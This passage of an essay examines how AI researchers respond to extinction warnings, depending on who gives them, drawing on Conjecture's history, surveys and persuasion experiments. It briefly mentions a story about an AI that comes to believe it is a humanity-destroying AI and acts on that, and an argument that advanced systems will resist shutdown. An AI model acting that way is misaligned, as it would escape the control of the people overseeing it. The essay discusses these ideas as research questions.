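The four cases are not fully independent, because three of them involve EleutherAI. Gao co-founded it, and most of the people who wrote the tuned lens paper worked there, as did McDonell and Reynolds, two of the three people who brought Janus's idea into an academic paper. Gao and colleagues also thanked McDonell and Reynolds for their feedback. One well-connected community may therefore account for much of the success in these three cases.

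Luck plays a large part in Olah's own account. He happened to know Nielsen just as deep learning was taking off, and the field was small enough for a newcomer to visit its main research groups. He isn't the only person at a leading laboratory without the usual credentials, and points out that Alec Radford, first author of the GPT-2 paper, has no doctorate. Yet when people write to ask Olah whether to go to university, he tells almost all of them to go. He makes an exception for those who have already finished a large project of their own without outside pressure and can afford to support themselves.

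## What happened when they spoke about extinction and policy

Olah and Gao kept publishing technical work while they worried about AI. Connor Leahy mostly stopped publishing it, and he has talked about extinction more often and more bluntly than either of them. His career is therefore the best test of whether researchers who respect someone for his code also take his claims about catastrophe seriously.

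### Conjecture's interpretability research

Leahy and Sid Black started the alignment company Conjecture in London in late 2021 with Gabriel Alfour, who had run a cryptocurrency software firm. When they announced it the following April, most of its founders and early staff were from EleutherAI. Its investors included Nat Friedman, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and Andrej Karpathy, a machine learning researcher formerly at OpenAI. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022 and grew from four employees to at least 22.

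Karpathy invested in the group after it had declared alignment its purpose, so at least one prominent researcher thought it worth backing. His investment is weaker evidence that he shared Leahy's fears, because investors also hope for a return.

Much of the company's early research was on interpretability. Black, Lee Sharkey and others proposed the "polytope lens". Many networks use neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Take a network with one input, *x*, and two such neurons:

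output = max(0, *x* − 1) + max(0, 2 − *x*).

When *x* is below 1, only the second neuron is active and the output is 2 − *x*. Between 1 and 2, both are active and the output is always 1. Above 2, only the first is active and the output is *x* − 1. The output follows a straight line within each stretch. With thousands of inputs, the stretches become many-sided regions called polytopes. Black and Sharkey suggested studying these regions instead of single neurons.

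Sharkey also led work on neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as the car-and-dog neurons in Olah's vision networks. A network may have learned more features than it has neurons, so that several features share each neuron. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the neurons' activity as a sum of features from a long list, and its training penalises it for using many of them:

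loss = (error in reproducing the activity)² + λ × (sum of feature strengths),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose two neurons both read 0.7, and the list contains car (1, 0), dog (0, 1) and boat (0.7, 0.7). Car and dog at strength 0.7 each reproduce the reading exactly, but so does boat at strength 1. The penalty is 1.4λ for the pair and only λ for the boat, so training favours the boat. In 2023 Anthropic used the same method on a small language model, and it became one of the main tools of interpretability.

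Janus, then a pseudonym shared by two people, also published "Simulators" while at Conjecture, and left in late 2022. At Conjecture, as at EleutherAI, Leahy ran the organisation while others did most of the research that colleagues noticed.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture changed direction in November 2022 and published its new plan, *Cognitive Emulation*, in February 2023. It proposed building AI systems whose limits people could predict. Conjecture thought this would be far simpler than building a general AI with the right goals, and a useful step toward one. The systems would solve problems in human-like steps that a person could follow, rather than produce good answers for reasons nobody understood.

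In an outline of the method, Conjecture contrasted it with a risky "default" path, in which developers train one superintelligent model as a core "brain", make it as general as possible and give it open access to tools. Conjecture wanted to train language models for specific, predictable tasks and use them sparingly, as parts of a larger program.

A firm might want AI to pay its invoices. On the default path, it would give one large model its mailbox and bank login. Under cognitive emulation, a small model might only read the amount on each invoice. Ordinary code would compare the amount with the order, and a second small model would draft a query if they differed. Neither model could empty the bank account, and someone could check every step.

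The parts would have to be very reliable, though. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). It is also not obvious that such simple parts could add up to anything as capable as a person.

Outsiders couldn't judge Conjecture's proposal because the company withheld most of the technical details, saying that other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. MIRI had kept research private for similar reasons. Three readers who discussed the proposal for a few hours were left mainly with questions, including which past work had shown how to build powerful systems that people can understand.

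On LessWrong, one commenter wrote that Conjecture's cognitive emulation proposal "massively" lowered their expectations of the company. The commenter thought a small organisation is useful when it makes components that others can add to their own work, as Conjecture had done with its interpretability research, but that cognitive emulation would matter only if Conjecture itself was extraordinarily successful. Another commenter liked the proposal because it was very different from other approaches and not obviously bad.

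EleutherAI had earned its standing with tools that other people could use, but cognitive emulation produced nothing that researchers could run. Several of Conjecture's interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after the change.

### The anonymous critique

In June 2023 two anonymous authors who worked on alignment published a long critique of Conjecture under the name Omega. They were glad that Leahy was making the public more aware of AI risk, although they disliked how some of the resulting articles framed it.

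Omega thought all of Conjecture's research combined would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than the standard for a main conference paper. In comments after publication, they added that their scepticism rested partly on the leaders' limited research record, and that no one on the team, including Leahy, was a senior technical expert. They recommended working at most other AI safety organisations over Conjecture.

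Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" and asked the authors to rewrite it as a set of questions. The table shows how the two sides differed on the main charges.

| Charge | What the critics offered as evidence | Conjecture's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The research was poor | Their reading of the company's posts, and its lack of peer-reviewed papers | Its output had been weak, as it had already said publicly |
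| Leahy misrepresented the company to investors and governments | Reports from people who wanted confidentiality | It could not respond to accusations with the details hidden |
| Leahy had sped up the race to build powerful AI | Stability AI recruited much of its first team from EleutherAI's server | OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to |
| Leahy had overstated his copy of GPT-2 | His own public correction | The critics were using mistakes he had admitted as evidence of low integrity |

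The charge of misrepresentation would be the most serious if true, but readers could not check it. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* objected that people accused of bad character should be able to face their accusers, and asked the critics to disclose any conflicts of interest. Conjecture had criticised effective altruists for funding and supporting the leading AI companies, and it also suspected that this disagreement over strategy was behind the attack.

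The critics' judgement of Conjecture's research is easier to assess because the posts were public and the company accepted much of the criticism. But the critics barely discussed sparse autoencoders, which turned out to be the most influential method Conjecture had worked on.

One commenter defended Conjecture by saying it was trying long shots, most of which were bound to fail. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind researcher whose newsletter Miles recorded, was not persuaded. He thought that anyone making this defense should give reasons to expect a success. Another commenter, who considered Leahy a colleague and didn't find the attack on his character convincing, still thought that only a few of Conjecture's posts were as good as they should have been.

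When Leahy's technical record came up, the critics mostly used it against him. They called even a partial copy of GPT-2 impressive for an undergraduate, but argued that his faulty measurements showed a lack of rigour. They also traced his changes of mind about releasing models. He decided in June 2019 to withhold his copy, then put it online that November, a week after OpenAI released the original. He later argued for open models at EleutherAI, then in 2022 introduced one of the most restrictive secrecy policies of any AI company.

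Other machine learning researchers engaged with Leahy or his company more privately or more politely. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, had warned Leahy in private that an open collective like EleutherAI would be hard to control. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers on MIRI, had a written discussion with Alfour in December 2022, which Conjecture published as part of a series with people from other organisations. But Hendrycks, Christiano and Shah all worked on AI safety already, so their willingness to engage shows little about how Leahy's warnings affected researchers who had never worried about extinction.

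### Leahy at ControlAI

Conjecture's growth slowed in 2023 because, according to the critics, it could not raise enough money. In March 2026 Leahy announced in a retrospective that the project was ending. He was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised, and is now its US executive director.

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. The first line of its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, appeals to the opinion of "top experts", so its public case rests on agreement among scientists rather than on anything its staff have built. The page links to a December 2025 Guardian report about scores of British parliamentarians who had joined a call to regulate the most powerful systems. Leahy wants superintelligence to be illegal worldwide, according to *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026).

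He attended the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023, and has testified before a committee of Canada's House of Commons. According to ControlAI's profile of him, he has briefed the governments of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and Singapore on extinction risk, and has appeared on Fox News, CNN and the BBC. Officials and producers were therefore willing to listen to him, but this doesn't show whether they agreed with him or what machine learning researchers think of him.

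The people who introduce Leahy to these audiences still cite EleutherAI, and they tend to exaggerate his achievements. ControlAI credits his early prominence to founding a community that "built the first open-source LLMs" (large language models), although OpenAI had published all of GPT-2 before EleutherAI existed. Improve the News, a news service, says he is best known for EleutherAI and adds that he "reverse-engineered" GPT-2 at 24, without mentioning that the copy was weak. When he discussed extinction and cognitive emulation in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), the introduction described EleutherAI as the largest online community devoted to language models.

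A machine learning researcher could look up the author lists and the perplexities. A legislator or a television producer is more like the journalist in Goldman's problem, and has to take EleutherAI as a kind of credential. IBTimes UK gave Leahy another credential, "whistleblower", in its headline *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027* (2026). The word normally means an insider who exposes an employer, but Leahy became known for copying OpenAI's work from outside.

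### Gwern and Miles on catastrophe

Gwern has written about catastrophe without campaigning. In 2022 he published a short story in which an AI reads about a fictional AI that destroys humanity, begins to suspect that the description fits it, and acts accordingly. Researchers defending the safety of imitation learning later answered six arguments against their position, including Gwern's idea and others by Yudkowsky, Christiano and Evan Hubinger. They noted that Gwern considered his scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

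This is serious treatment for fiction by a pseudonymous writer. Gwern had described a specific way training could go wrong, and someone who studies imitation can assess that without knowing anything about who proposed it.

Gwern approached arms races as a forecaster. He wrote in 2022 that China was "overrated probably", which would have given the US less reason to hurry, but the rise of DeepSeek weakened that argument. Leahy's case against racing doesn't depend on who is ahead, so a wrong guess about China wouldn't undermine it. Before the 2023 summit, he argued that if people build systems more capable than themselves and fail to control them, the future will belong to those systems. No event short of that catastrophe would settle whether he is right.

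Miles had warned about superintelligence from the start, but mostly while explaining other people's research. In June 2024 he released *AI Ruined My Year*, a video about the events of 2023 and his alarm at them. By then he could point to public warnings from Hinton and Bengio, much as he had once relied on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". His new subject was harder for researchers to check, because they can't look up whether he is right to be so worried.

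### The speaker or the message

One explanation for Leahy's mixed reception is that people have credibility only in the subject they work on, and that it fades after they stop. EleutherAI's models showed that he could bring together people who built large networks, but not that he knew what a superintelligence would do. The dispute over Conjecture fits this explanation well. The critics already feared AI, so his message can't have put them off, and they complained mainly about his company's research and his conduct. His credibility hasn't faded in the press, however, which still introduces him by his work at EleutherAI years after he left to run Conjecture.

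The other explanation is that many people resist the warning no matter who gives it. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and he has dismissed the danger of extinction even when they warned of it.

In September 2026 several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The next day, Newport (2026) replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether it is possible. He considered the idea of models designing ever better successors a trope from the 1960s. Cal Newport is an imperfect example because he is a computer scientist and popular writer rather than a machine learning researcher. But if people who build the models didn't persuade him, a longer list of publications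 would hardly have helped Leahy.

The resistance is far from universal. In May 2023 Leahy and hundreds of others, including AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the same week as the Anthropic employees' posts, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Hours later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Seeing the technology's progress up close, as Clark did, may do more to change a researcher's mind than the reputation of anyone warning about it.

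The first explanation accounts better for Leahy's loss of standing, and the second for why LeCun and Newport reject the claim itself. It's hard to separate the two much further using Leahy's history, because within about two years he changed jobs, published less that researchers could use and became much louder about extinction. Olah and Jacob Steinhardt are a useful comparison because both took AI risk seriously and kept producing research that their colleagues used, with no obvious loss of standing. But both have also spoken about the risk far more mildly than Leahy.

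## What surveys and experiments show about messengers

Studies of many researchers are more likely than Leahy's history to separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the message. Since 2022, several people have tested how researchers respond to warnings about AI. They learned a fair amount about what researchers like to read, but much less about who changes their minds.

### Eight introductions to AI risk

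In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a pilot survey of randomly chosen authors from three leading machine learning conferences. About 28 people read or watched eight short introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The table shows the ranks, with a range where several introductions scored about the same.

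| Author | Background | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Machine learning researcher | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates | Interviewer of AI researchers | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman | Language model researcher | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell | Computer science professor | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher | 6–7 | No rank | 4–7 |
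| Ajeya Cotra | Analyst at Open Philanthropy | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher at Open Philanthropy | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

In their written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and for material from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or extinction. Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical material by and for machine learning researchers, and that the texts most popular among effective altruists may not persuade this audience.

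Two of the rankings don't fit this conclusion well. Christiano had done machine learning research at OpenAI, but participants liked his talk less than most of the others. Gates, who is not an AI researcher, came second with a talk that discussed alignment and existential risk throughout. The talk reported what machine learning researchers had told Gates in interviews, so participants were hearing their own colleagues' opinions. They also knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them. Gates doubted that this raised the score much, because participants criticised the talk quite freely.

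People can also like a text without being persuaded by it. Steinhardt's winning series, about how AI systems change as they grow, barely mentioned alignment and made no explicit claim about extinction. One reader of the results pointed out that an article with nothing about AI risk could have won. Another guessed that a typical researcher would carry on as before after reading Steinhardt's posts, while someone who watched Gates would at least know the basic arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

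### Long conversations

The interviews behind Gates's talk are better evidence of changed minds. In February and March 2022 Gates spoke to 97 researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of two arguments: that very intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers were split on both. Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

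Those figures are high for one conversation with someone from outside the field. They make it hard to believe that researchers dismiss the subject just because an outsider raises it. But the researchers were reporting on themselves to the person who interviewed them, and Gates had no comparison group.

As a master's and then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Marius Hobbhahn had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety with academics, most of them doctoral students. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he wrote that most were curious and asked sensible questions. But even those who came to think the problem very important rarely changed their research. Many preferred to describe their existing work as safety research.

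Hobbhahn found that people were less likely to take him seriously if he opened with extinction, and some suspected he was after attention. If he opened with a technical problem, such as how little anyone understands about the inside of a neural network, he could often discuss extinction half an hour later. He was the speaker in both cases, so his credentials can't explain the difference.

Hobbhahn also noticed that academics tended to ignore a blog post but took a paper seriously, even one that no journal had reviewed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was one of the papers he found useful to send, which supports Miles's decision to build a video around it. However, Hobbhahn didn't send the same text in both formats, and papers usually contain more evidence than blog posts.

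Hobbhahn found professors and postdoctoral researchers the most dismissive, though he had talked to only a handful. He suggested that this was because their status depended on their present field, they outranked him, and years of watching AI fall short of what was promised had made them sceptical. Of these reasons, only the difference in rank concerns the messenger. When a commenter asked which senior academics had taken him seriously, Hobbhahn thought it was mostly those who already expected AI to transform the world soon.

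### Four articles assigned at random

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to a proper experiment. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. A computer assigned each person one of four readings:

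- Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", a summary of the alignment problem.
- An extract from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, which describes a dramatic near future.
- An extract from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which deals mainly with other technologies.
- A WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the control.

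Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. One statement was that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but none of the readings had a statistically significant effect.

The experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each article. Suppose that people's ratings typically changed by amounts that differed by 1 point from person to person. The uncertainty in the difference between two articles would then be

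√(1/22 + 1/22) = 0.30 points,

and a difference would have to reach about 0.6 points to be statistically significant. If Russell's text had moved one reader in three by a full point and the control had moved nobody, Field would probably have missed it.

Field's other results suggest that many researchers had never properly encountered the argument from anyone. "Instrumental convergence" is the technical name for the idea behind MIRI's and Leahy's warnings about resources. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

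People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks were overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

Some of the sceptics had read the argument closely enough to object to it. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another said the text naively extended a line on a graph. These are objections to the content, and a more respected author would have faced them too.

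### Soares at Harvard

These studies used no texts by Yudkowsky, Leahy, Gwern or Miles. The closest thing to a test of someone from this history was a public talk that Nate Soares of MIRI gave at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spent 13 minutes on the case for expecting extinction, then answered questions and counterarguments, first from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, and then from the audience.

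Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

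| Earlier exposure to the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The results are only weak evidence that Soares persuades beginners but puts off experts. The experts were just ten people, who had rated their own knowledge of the risk argument, and two of them account for the whole drop. If each expert had a 22% chance of raising their estimate, like the people who had heard a great deal, the chance that none of the ten would do so is 0.78¹⁰, or about 8%, which is unlikely but not remarkable.

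The audience was also very different from one at a machine learning conference. Eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers in any subject, and people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with a very blunt title. Kestin and Soares had no control group, so an equally long talk by a Harvard professor might have done as well or better. Soares was both the speaker and an investigator, so he had an interest in the result.

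### Separating the author from the text

Yale psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues divided persuasion into who says what to whom, according to an eCampusOntario textbook chapter. In the studies of AI researchers, both the messenger and the message differed. Russell, an eminent professor, wrote a fairly restrained summary of alignment, while Aschenbrenner, who is much less established, wrote a vivid story about the next few years. If readers prefer Russell, they may be responding to his name, his tone, his evidence or the modesty of his claim.

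One reader of Gates and Burns's results suggested getting around this by swapping the names on the same texts, so that some researchers would see Cotra's essay under the name of a prominent machine learning researcher. The invented ratings below show what that experiment would add.

| | Under Steinhardt's name | Under Cotra's name |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's text | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Cotra's text | 4.8 | 4.0 |

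A survey without the swap gives only the 6.0 and the 4.0, which can't show what caused the two-point gap. The other two cells show that the text matters more than the name, which is worth 0.5 points on Steinhardt's text and 0.8 on Cotra's. A pattern like that would mean that a respected author's name helps a bold claim more than a cautious one, which would matter a great deal for people who warn about extinction.

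Gates liked the idea but expected to lack the money, time and access to researchers it needed. Gates also thought people could already treat the importance of status as fairly well established, given the survey, Hobbhahn's experience and many anecdotes. The survey is weaker evidence than that suggests, because Christiano did badly in it and Gates did well.

### Oppenheimer and Pravda

Hovland and Weiss (1951) had made such a swap long before, on other subjects. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, they gave students in a Yale history course four short articles on current controversies, each ending with the name of an author or publication. Most of the students trusted half the names, and few trusted the other half. Each article had a version for and a version against, and either version could carry a trusted or a less trusted name. Students gave their opinions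 five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later.

The table shows the immediate effect as a net figure, the percentage who moved toward the article's conclusion minus the percentage who moved away.

| Topic | Trusted source | Distrusted source | Net change, trusted | Net change, distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are atomic submarines practicable? | Robert Oppenheimer | *Pravda* | 36.0% | 0.0% |
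| Is industry to blame for the steel shortage? | A planning board's bulletin | An anti-union columnist | 22.9% | −3.8% |
| Should antihistamines need a prescription? | A medical journal | A picture magazine | 22.6% | 13.3% |
| Will television close cinemas? | *Fortune* | A film gossip columnist | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| All four | | | 23.0% | 6.6% |

The same words were more than three times as effective when attributed to a trusted source. The gossip columnist was more persuasive than *Fortune* about cinemas, perhaps because she wrote about films, but with about 30 students in each group, the difference is a single student.

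The students learned about as much whichever name they saw. They answered 84.0% of the quiz questions correctly after reading sources they trusted and 81.5% after reading sources they distrusted. Hovland and Weiss concluded that distrust keeps people from accepting an argument but not from learning it.

Four weeks later, the advantage had gone:

trusted: 23.0 − 10.7 = 12.3%

distrusted: 6.6 + 7.4 = 14.0%.

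Psychologists call the delayed rise in agreement with a distrusted source the "sleeper effect". Hovland and Weiss thought the students had stopped connecting the argument with its source, so it came to mind without the reason for rejecting it. Forgetting the source was a less likely explanation, because most of the students could still name it after four weeks.

Later reviewers were more critical of the sleeper effect than of the immediate effect of credibility. They pointed out that the rise in distrusted sources' influence was seldom statistically significant by itself. Experimenters had usually relied on the contrast with trusted sources, whose influence fell. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects*, a 2004 synthesis by Kumkale and Albarracín found that the effect occurs reliably under certain conditions, such as when people think hard about the message as they receive it.

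Machine learning researchers who read an argument carefully might meet that condition. If so, an outsider's warning could become more persuasive to them after they stop thinking about the outsider. This probably wouldn't happen with Yudkowsky or, by now, with Leahy. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when a speaker is so closely tied to a position that people think of the speaker whenever they think of the position.

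Yale students in 1951 were very different from researchers judging a claim about their own field, who can check some of it for themselves. The experiment also mostly tested trustworthiness. Readers doubted *Pravda* because of its motives, whereas a researcher who ignores a self-taught writer usually doubts the writer's competence. Most important, the students had to read what Hovland gave them, while a busy researcher can stop at an unfamiliar name. Standing may matter most when a researcher is deciding whether to read on.

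### Running the test on AI researchers

Hovland and Weiss had no group that read the articles without a name, so they couldn't tell whether trusted names helped or distrusted names hurt. A test on AI researchers would need such a group. If a text did as well under an unknown name as under no name, outsiders would only be missing the advantage of a trusted name. If it did worse, readers would be rating the text lower because of the unknown name.

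The experimenter could also change what readers know about the author's aims. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes such an experiment on why conversations with an AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In some conditions the content stayed the same, but participants heard beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, or that they were entering a debate. If belief falls less under one of these conditions than in an ordinary conversation, the AI's apparent neutrality must explain part of the usual effect. To test a warning about extinction in the same way, the experimenter could tell one group that the author campaigns for a halt to AI development.

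That makes four groups: a respected author, an unknown one, no name, and a known campaigner. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups, each group needs about

16 × (spread of individual changes)² / *d*²

people. With a spread of 1 point, as in the calculation for Field's survey, and a difference of 0.3 points, that is 178 people per group and 712 altogether.

A sample of that size is feasible. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey in which the research group invited about 20,000 authors from six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies, a rate of 15%. At the same rate, a name-swap test would take about 4,700 invitations. Paying $50 per reply, as AI Impacts has done, would cost roughly $36,000.

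Using false names would be more awkward, because some researchers would recognise a well-known essay and few eminent people would lend their names to one they hadn't written. An experimenter could avoid both problems by asking a prominent researcher and an unknown one to write something new together, then showing each group only one of the names. Recording how many people in each group opened the text would also be useful.

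### AI progress as a rival explanation

Everyone in such a test would read at about the same time, so it would also control for improvements in AI. A researcher who doubted MIRI's argument in 2014 had to imagine a machine that could make plans and act on them, but by 2026 could watch one do so on the web. Researchers may have become more receptive over those years without changing their opinion of any messenger.

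Hobbhahn couldn't separate the two in his own case. His conversations had become much easier by 2022, and he listed several possible reasons. His explanations might have improved, people might have trusted him more once he was a doctoral student, respected academics had begun to work on the problem, and models had become good enough for people to picture the danger.

Many insiders cite the technology itself as what persuaded them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support work on ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote that after a decade in the field she was still surprised every few months by how fast it moved. But people are not very reliable at identifying what persuaded them. Someone who first read the argument on a forum in 2015 may remember only the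 AI model that later made it seem real.

Larger surveys found that the median date by which researchers expected human-level AI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If progress were enough to make the danger believable, the estimated risk should have risen too. But AI Impacts found that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5% in both years. The median can hide a rise among people who were already worried, and the 2023 survey came less than a year after ChatGPT, but the unchanged figure is still evidence against the simplest version of this explanation.

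The 5% median also casts doubt on the idea that researchers needed the right messenger to take the risk seriously at all. Those who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. A typical researcher apparently accepted a small chance of catastrophe without much persuasion. The outsiders' harder task was to convince researchers that the chance was much higher, or that 5% was reason enough to change what they did.

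Opinion about what to do may have moved further since. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That is a different question from the probability of extinction, so the two results can't be compared directly.

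Most of these surveys question a new sample each time. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts, which could show whether individuals change their minds after a new model appears or after someone they respect speaks out. Sometimes evidence of AI progress and a respected person's warning arrive together. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had known the arguments for years, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Any researcher who took notice heard about both the pace of AI and a respected colleague's alarm from the same statement.
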